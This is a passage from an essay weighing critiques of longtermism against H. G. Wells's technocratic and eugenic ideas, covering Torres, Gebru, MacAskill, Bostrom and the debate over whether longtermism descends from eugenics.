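The historian Peter Bowler, in a book on how writers imagined the future, found that optimistic and pessimistic visions of technology had always existed side by side. He associated optimism mainly with scientists and engineers and pessimism with literary people, but admitted that this was too simple and that Wells was divided between the two. The philosopher John Gray, in his 2017 review *A History of the Future*, found Bowler's framework superficial. He thought the optimists were often the dangerous ones, because they wanted to use technology to remake other people.

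One of Gray's examples is the film *Things to Come* (1936), for which Wells wrote the screenplay. After a war destroys civilization, an elite of airmen, scientists and engineers cleans up the world. Jorge Luis Borges, reviewing the film at the time, remarked that most tyrants already owed their power to their control of technology. Gray concludes that new inventions do not make people kinder or more reasonable, and that the most powerful will have the biggest say in what counts as improvement.

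This is a good reason to distrust an elite that cannot be removed, and it applies to technocracy with or without eugenics. The review is less careful about history. Gray writes that Wells never renounced the view of progress behind his remark in *Anticipations* that the inefficient "will have to go", but he overlooks the 1940 declaration. Gray also lists European fascism among the regimes that Wells hoped would transform humanity, without mentioning Wells's attacks on it.

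### The argument and what longtermists accept

Critics who use Wells against longtermism attribute to both an argument like this:

1. The interests of people in the long future outweigh those of people now living.
2. A trained few can foresee that future and steer toward it.
3. So the few may override people now living, or sacrifice them.

In 1901 Wells believed the whole argument for rule by an educated few for the sake of the future, and he held parts of it for much longer. In *Anticipations* he ranked people by their "claim upon the future". In *A Modern Utopia* a samurai alone in the mountains thinks about the death of the sun and tells the stars that "they should not escape us in the end". Wells wrote in 1928 that immortality "lies in the race and not in our individual selves", and that everyone had a supreme duty to subordinate personal life to creating a world directorate. He was confident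 that experts could plan the future. He also accepted overriding people, through killing with an opiate in 1901 and wars of pacification in 1928.

Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires the assumption that a large enough future benefit makes it permissible to harm people now. Wells supplied this assumption in 1901 by defining right conduct as whatever served the direction of the universe.

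The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold a version of the first premise. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), they argued that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are among the best for the far future. They did not rank people as Wells did. In their argument, a future person's interests count for no more than a living person's, and the future matters more only because far more people could live then.

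They claim much less foresight than Wells did. Greaves has written at length about how little anyone knows of the distant effects of ordinary actions. The two argued that a few actions are exceptions, mainly those that change the chance of a lasting outcome such as human extinction. Someone who tracks asteroids does not need to know what humanity will do in the year 3000. This partly avoids Orwell's objection, though estimates of most such risks are still guesses by a small number of people.

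Neither of them asserts the conclusion. Their argument about what people ought to do covers only cases in which the best option for the future does not involve seriously wronging anyone, such as choosing where to give money. It leaves open what they would say about cases in which the best option does involve a serious wrong.

### Torres and the charge of atrocity

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021 that longtermism could license atrocities. The worry starts from a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risks (risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save a hundred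 million lives in expectation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was sympathetic to much of Bostrom's work, used a thought experiment to show where such calculations could lead. The CIA tells the American president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who or where he is. On Bostrom's figure, removing the threat is worth ten billion lives, over a hundred times the population of Germany, so a president who accepted this calculation might destroy the whole country. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that treating extinction as the overriding concern could justify almost anything.

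The usual reply is that longtermism is a view about what matters and does not imply that any means of achieving it are acceptable. Avital Balwit made this point against Torres on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it is plausibly wrong to harm people even when this would have the best outcome. Wells recognized no such limit in 1901. But many philosophers who believe in rights think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and a longtermist calculation can always include enough future lives to meet that condition. The reply works only for people who treat some rights as absolute or refuse to let tiny probabilities of vast benefits decide the matter.

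MacAskill also argues in the book that calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice. This answers the German case fairly well, because the intelligence could easily be wrong and a nuclear attack on Germany might start the war that ends humanity. Appealing to moral uncertainty helps less than its defenders hope. A person who is unsure which ethical theory is true has reason to avoid acts that count as murder under several theories, but if she weighs the theories by how much is at stake under each, the one under which 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake may still outweigh the rest.

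MacAskill's warning against lock-in, in which one set of values gains permanent control, is the reply that bears most directly on Wells. He points out that almost any past society would have made terrible values permanent if it could have, and he wants a world where many moral views survive and people keep debating them. Wells also feared stagnation, but he wanted everyone to accept the world state first and argue within it.

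Torres is right that longtermism combined with a simple rule of maximizing expected value would permit atrocities. Other moral beliefs protect against this, but a longtermist in power would have to hold on to them even when violating them had the higher expected value.

### Unelected expertise

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised their own field in "Democratising Risk" (2021). They argued that its leading approach rested on a moral outlook that few people share, combining longtermism, utilitarian ethics and faith in technology. In their view, a small, unrepresentative group had too much influence, because it was using this outlook to decide which dangers to study and what governments should do about them. Cremer and Kemp feared that talk of extinction would encourage emergency powers and mass surveillance. They wanted a more varied field and a way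 for the public to have a say in its recommendations.

Longtermists can answer that future people have no vote, so someone has to speak for them. But nobody can check whether that person is right about what future people want, and Wells also thought he was speaking for the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley gave a better answer in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves co-edited. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. In their view, longtermists should ask democratic governments only for that much, because citizens would not accept the sacrifices that strong longtermism might demand. Under this proposal, experts advise governments and voters can reject the advice.

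Critics doubt that power will stay with voters. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the journalist Adam Becker attacked technology billionaires who have decided what humanity's future should be and are rich enough to pursue it without asking anyone. Some longtermists share the worry. Also in 2025, Forethought, a research group that MacAskill helped to found, published a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey, and Davidson and his colleagues warned that AI systems could replace them. Wells had assumed the same dependence on people in 1901, when he expected engineers to take power because nobody could run the machines without them.

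## Whether longtermism descends from eugenics

The argument about expert rule compares longtermists with Wells but does not claim that they got anything from him. Other critics make a historical claim. They think longtermism grew out of the eugenics movement of Wells's lifetime and still carries its aims or its prejudices. The argument has four steps:

1. British writers of Wells's time joined the fear that humanity would decline or die out to a programme of eugenics.
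2. Julian Huxley, who wrote *The Science of Life* with Wells and his son and later became president of the Eugenics Society, promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body and mind.
3. Transhumanists, above all Nick Bostrom, helped found longtermism.
4. So longtermism carries eugenic aims or attitudes.

The premises are mostly true, though the first and third need qualifying. The conclusion does not follow from them without much more evidence.

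### Gebru, Torres and Harper

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres published the best-known version of this argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They divided the history of eugenics into two waves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Jaiswal (2025), dates the first wave from Galton's work to the wave's decline in the 1970s, and the second from the 1990s. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenicists hoped genetic engineering and other new technology would improve people within a single generation.

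Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave of eugenics, along with six movements they think share its ancestry. These are extropianism (the first organized transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon far surpass ours), cosmism (the hope of colonizing and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (a community devoted to clearer thinking), effective altruism and longtermism. The initials of all seven spell TESCREAL. Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru.

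The paper is mainly about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces that goal to Anglo-American eugenics. It also says that racism, classism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement pursuing the goal. The claim about where ideas came from needs different evidence from the claim about what people think now.

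Torres (2023) had already made the charge against longtermism in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series of articles for the website Truthdig. In the opening article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and compared Huxley's hope that humanity would "at last be consciously fulfilling its real destiny" with *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord urges humanity to fulfil its long-term potential. Ord thinks this would probably involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today".

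The literary scholar Tyler Harper had covered some of the same history two years earlier, and more calmly, in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021). The essay reviews *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan's history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out. Harper complained that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, and he thought the omission was deliberate. Moynihan instead describes the eugenics of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, for instance, as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". But Harper also called it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to claim that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. He wanted people who study extinction to face the history of their subject, and he granted that preventing extinction is a laudable aim.

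### Wells's small part in the argument

These critics hardly use Wells. In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres covers thinkers from Plato to Bostrom and mentions Wells once, as "the eugenicist" who imagined humanity splitting into two degenerate species in *The Time Machine*. Harper quotes about ten of Wells's contemporaries but never mentions him. Gebru and Torres's argument draws on Galton and Huxley and does not depend on Wells.

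*Human Extinction* (Torres 2024) traces the idea of extinction from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present, and Wells is one of many figures in it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), a shorter history, gives him more space. It opens with an epigraph from his essay "The Extinction of Man", and its pages on speculative fiction treat *Anticipations* as the founding text of futures studies, without mentioning what Wells proposed in that book to do to people he considered unfit. Torres could have found much stronger evidence in *Anticipations* than in *The Time Machine*, which contains no eugenic programme.

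Longtermists have quoted Wells with approval. Ord opens his chapter on humanity's potential with a passage from "The Discovery of the Future", a January 1902 lecture in which Wells suggested that "all the past is but the beginning of a beginning". Wells had published *Anticipations* two months earlier. But the passage is about how much may lie ahead, and a reader can share that hope without knowing or accepting anything in that book.

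The critics leave out one real line of influence. In *Daedalus* (1923), the short book on the future of science that Harper discusses, Haldane wrote that the very mention of the future suggests Wells. He cited *Anticipations* for its excessively cautious forecast about flying machines, not for its eugenics. Wells was therefore at most a minor influence on transhumanism. He is more useful as a comparison, because he spelled out what someone who ranked living people by their value to the future might do.

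### Fear of decline and fear of extinction

Harper's evidence for the first premise is strong. The eugenicist Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". F. C. S. Schiller, the Oxford philosopher who had complained that Wells distrusted eugenics, argued in 1924 that humanity's future had always been precarious and that eugenics could secure it. Ronald Fisher, who helped to unite Darwin's theory with genetics, asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilizations from decaying. In 1936 Huxley warned that unless people widely adopted eugenics, "humanity will gradually destroy itself".

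Most of these writers, however, feared the decline of a nation or a civilization, not the end of the species. The surgeon Charles Bond even recommended an extinction, telling the Eugenics Society in 1928 that "we ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race," by which he meant the descendants of the feeble poor. A longtermist who wants to keep humanity alive is not continuing that project.

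Harper also quotes a claim by Haldane that only growing babies outside the womb had saved civilization from ruin, because its "less desirable members" were having more children than the rest. In *Daedalus*, the sentence is part of an essay that Haldane imagines a rather stupid undergraduate reading to his tutor 150 years later. Haldane took the idea seriously, but this comic framing makes it harder to treat the sentence as his considered opinion. He opposed compulsory sterilization in the 1930s.

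Wells mostly kept the two fears apart. In "The Extinction of Man", first published in 1894, he suggested that giant crabs, octopuses, ants or a new disease might wipe out humanity, but offered no eugenic remedy. When he argued for preventing births, in 1901, his reason was the efficiency of the coming world state, not the survival of the species.

People had also worried about extinction long before Galton. Beard and Torres describe Lord Byron musing that men might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, and in 1826 Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, in which a plague kills nearly everyone. Eugenicists took over this existing fear and offered eugenics as a remedy, so someone can inherit the fear without accepting eugenics.

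### From Huxley to Bostrom

The second premise is true. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres dates Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society to 1959–1962, just after his best-known essay on transhumanism (1957). Huxley's essay is mostly about ending poverty, disease and ignorance so that people can discover what they are capable of. Huxley also calls for a population policy that puts the quality of people before their number, as one would expect from a eugenicist.

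It is less clear how much the later transhumanist movement owed Huxley. Globaia, in an online guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. The extropians, who came between Huxley and Bostrom, were more interested in life extension, freezing the dead and free markets than in anything the Eugenics Society had promoted. Still, Bostrom accepted the connection in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), which discusses *Daedalus* and credits Huxley with the word.

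Bostrom's importance to longtermism is also clear. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, credits him with the term "existential risk" and with founding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to which many early longtermists belonged. Beard and Torres describe the first phase of research on existential risk, in the early 2000s, as explicitly transhumanist. In the primer on longtermism and eugenics, Torres explains how Bostrom's estimates of the future population, such as 10<sup>38</sup> people per century in our part of the universe, persuaded some effective altruists that they should focus on the far future.

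But the effective altruists Ord and William MacAskill began with global poverty, and Torres traces their starting point to Peter Singer's 1972 article on famine, which argues that distance makes no moral difference. Longtermists say the same about distance in time, a view the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had defended in 1874, nine years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent of humanity, because it would also end humanity's future. Neither his argument nor those about distance depend on improving anyone's genes.

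Ord gives the study of existential risk a different origin. In his account, existential risk was an influential idea throughout the Cold War, but philosophers discussed it under the heading of nuclear ethics because the danger of nuclear war overshadowed all others. So longtermism has at least two sources besides the one in the third premise.

### Bostrom on "dysgenic pressures"

The most direct evidence of old eugenic ideas in the new field is a paragraph in Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning pressures that lower a population's genetic quality, among the ways humanity might survive but never fulfil its potential. He suggests that advanced civilization may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places more intellectually accomplished people seemed to be having fewer children. If this continued for a long time, "we might evolve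 into a less brainy but more fertile species".

Torres quotes this sentence and the one before it in Truthdig but leaves out the rest of the entry, where Bostrom plays down the danger. He points out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he considers it unsettled whether ability really improved. He expects genetic engineering to let parents choose traits linked to intelligence and health. He concludes that human evolution is so slow that other developments will overtake the trend before it matters.

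Wells had the same worry in *Anticipations* and gave it far more weight, since he proposed keeping perhaps half the world from having children. Bostrom proposes no restriction on anyone. In the entry just before this one, he warns that a misguided world government might stop technological progress for good, whereas Wells advocated a world state.

The paragraph is still open to criticism because Bostrom has to assume that people who achieve less intellectually have inherited less ability. Wells and his co-authors were more careful in 1930, at least about class, when they pointed out that meanness and luck can make a person rich. In a later chapter, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg stated that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies.

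Torres reads these passages in light of an email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a graduate student. In it he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologized in January 2023, when he learned that someone had found the email. He repudiated it and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics in the usual sense of the word, while noting that some bioethicists extend it to letting IVF parents screen their embryos. According to a statement he later posted, Oxford investigated and found that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

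Torres is right that the apology did not retract the factual claim as clearly as it condemned the language. But the 2002 entry does not mention race. Torres infers a racial meaning from the fact that white people then tended to have fewer children than other groups. That fact shows how a racist might use the passage, but not what Bostrom meant by it.

### Coercion and choice

Transhumanists usually argue that they want to expand people's choices, unlike the old eugenicists, who wanted to restrict them. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns the coercion of twentieth-century eugenics and rejects its assumptions about race and class. Philosophers call the transhumanist approach liberal eugenics because parents, not the state, would select the traits.

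California sterilized some 20,000 people against their will, and a couple choosing among their own embryos does nothing comparable to anyone. Much of transhumanism is not eugenics in the usual sense, because an adult who takes a drug to live longer is not influencing who has children. Gebru and Torres can call transhumanism a second wave of eugenics only if they count any attempt to improve human beings through technology as eugenics, and they would then have to explain why vaccination and schooling do not count.

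Embryo selection is a harder case. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated that selecting embryos over ten generations, all produced in a laboratory, might raise IQ by as much as 130 points. That would change a population far more than anything Wells imagined. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling cruder versions, which offer IVF patients predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

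Torres thinks liberal eugenics would be illiberal in practice. In 2011, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a good reason to expect this. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, as the bioethicist Julian Savulescu had argued, then in a prejudiced society they ought to choose whatever traits the prejudice favours. Parents who refused would be doing wrong, and a government might feel entitled to discourage them. Savulescu once argued that if scientists found a safe biological way to make people more moral, everyone should have to use it.

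A few proposals would give the state a more direct role again. In 2012, when asked how he would design a eugenics programme, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested taxing or paying parents according to each child's expected value to society. Torres concedes that this was a fictional exercise. Wells had seriously proposed similar financial pressures.

Free choice about embryos can lead toward coercion, but it need not, and a longtermist does not have to favour either one. Someone who works on preventing pandemics so that ordinary humans can live for another million years is a longtermist with no interest in changing human nature. Ord's hope that humanity will transform itself adds to his case for reducing existential risk, but without that hope, extinction would still be a loss because billions of possible descendants would never live.

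### One bundle or several movements

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objected that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan did find the acronym useful for pointing out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect intelligence descended from ours to spread through space, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections but want different laws.

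Brennan's objection weakens the argument from descent, although the article is not about eugenics. If a longtermist can reject transhumanism, tracing longtermism to eugenics through transhumanism does not show what that longtermist believes. Gebru and Torres accept part of this, since they acknowledge, as Jaiswal reports, that not everyone trying to build artificial general intelligence subscribes to these ideologies.

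Torres answers that the old attitudes persist under new names. The Truthdig article lists Bostrom's email, a chapter in which Sandberg and Savulescu used data from *The Bell Curve* (a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and intelligence), and MacAskill's suggestion that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability could keep technology advancing if the population shrank. It also quotes Carla Zoe Cremer, who observes that effective altruists prize intelligence so highly that surveys sometimes ask for members' IQ. Torres admits that some longtermists hold none of these views, but maintains that influential ones express or tolerate them.

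Some of Torres's examples are weak. MacAskill was discussing economic stagnation, and wanting more scientists does not imply contempt for everyone else. Torres also includes Singer's argument in the 1980s that parents and doctors may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn. This recalls the one kind of killing on hereditary grounds that Wells still accepted in *A Modern Utopia*, but Singer made the argument decades before the term "longtermism" existed, and Torres notes that Singer now seems to regard longtermism as potentially dangerous.

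The rest are enough to embarrass the people concerned, but they cannot show how common such attitudes are. To find out, someone would have to compare longtermists with similar groups, such as other academics or programmers. If a survey found more prejudice among longtermists, that would be a serious criticism, and it would not depend on Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism".

Torres argues more persuasively, in the Truthdig history, that each new version of eugenics comes with a promise that it is scientific and free of the old prejudices. Wells is a good example, though Torres does not use him. In 1901 Wells promised a test of individuals, then used racial stereotypes to predict who would fail it. A longtermist who says that only intelligence matters could make the same mistake by trusting a test that measures schooling or background. Bostrom's statements against racism therefore do not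 settle the matter by themselves, and it is reasonable to examine the evidence he and his colleagues rely on.

### Origin and truth

Even if the whole genealogy were correct, it would not show that longtermism is false or harmful, because a belief can come from bad people and still be true. Fisher developed much of modern statistics while campaigning for eugenics, and medical researchers use his methods without supporting eugenics.

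Some early campaigners against nuclear weapons also supported eugenics. Beard and Torres give the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, an honourable place in the history of existential risk. In 1929, Bertrand Russell had defended sterilizing some people with mental disabilities. Another signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, spent decades promoting the use of sperm from outstanding men. Nobody concludes from this that nuclear disarmament is a form of eugenics. Early books on environmental collapse were, in Beard and Torres's words, "dripping with racial prejudice", but Torres does not regard that as a reason to ignore climate change.

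A belief's origin does matter when people hold the belief because someone earlier wanted it to be true. Sidgwick's claim that happiness counts equally whenever it occurs does not depend on any evidence that eugenicists collected, so their prejudices give no reason to doubt it. But the claim that less intelligent people are outbreeding the rest depends on empirical evidence. Bostrom and Sandberg cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s to support it, and Torres found that one of the papers had compared white and nonwhite Americans on vocabulary tests and treated the scores as a good measure of general intelligence.
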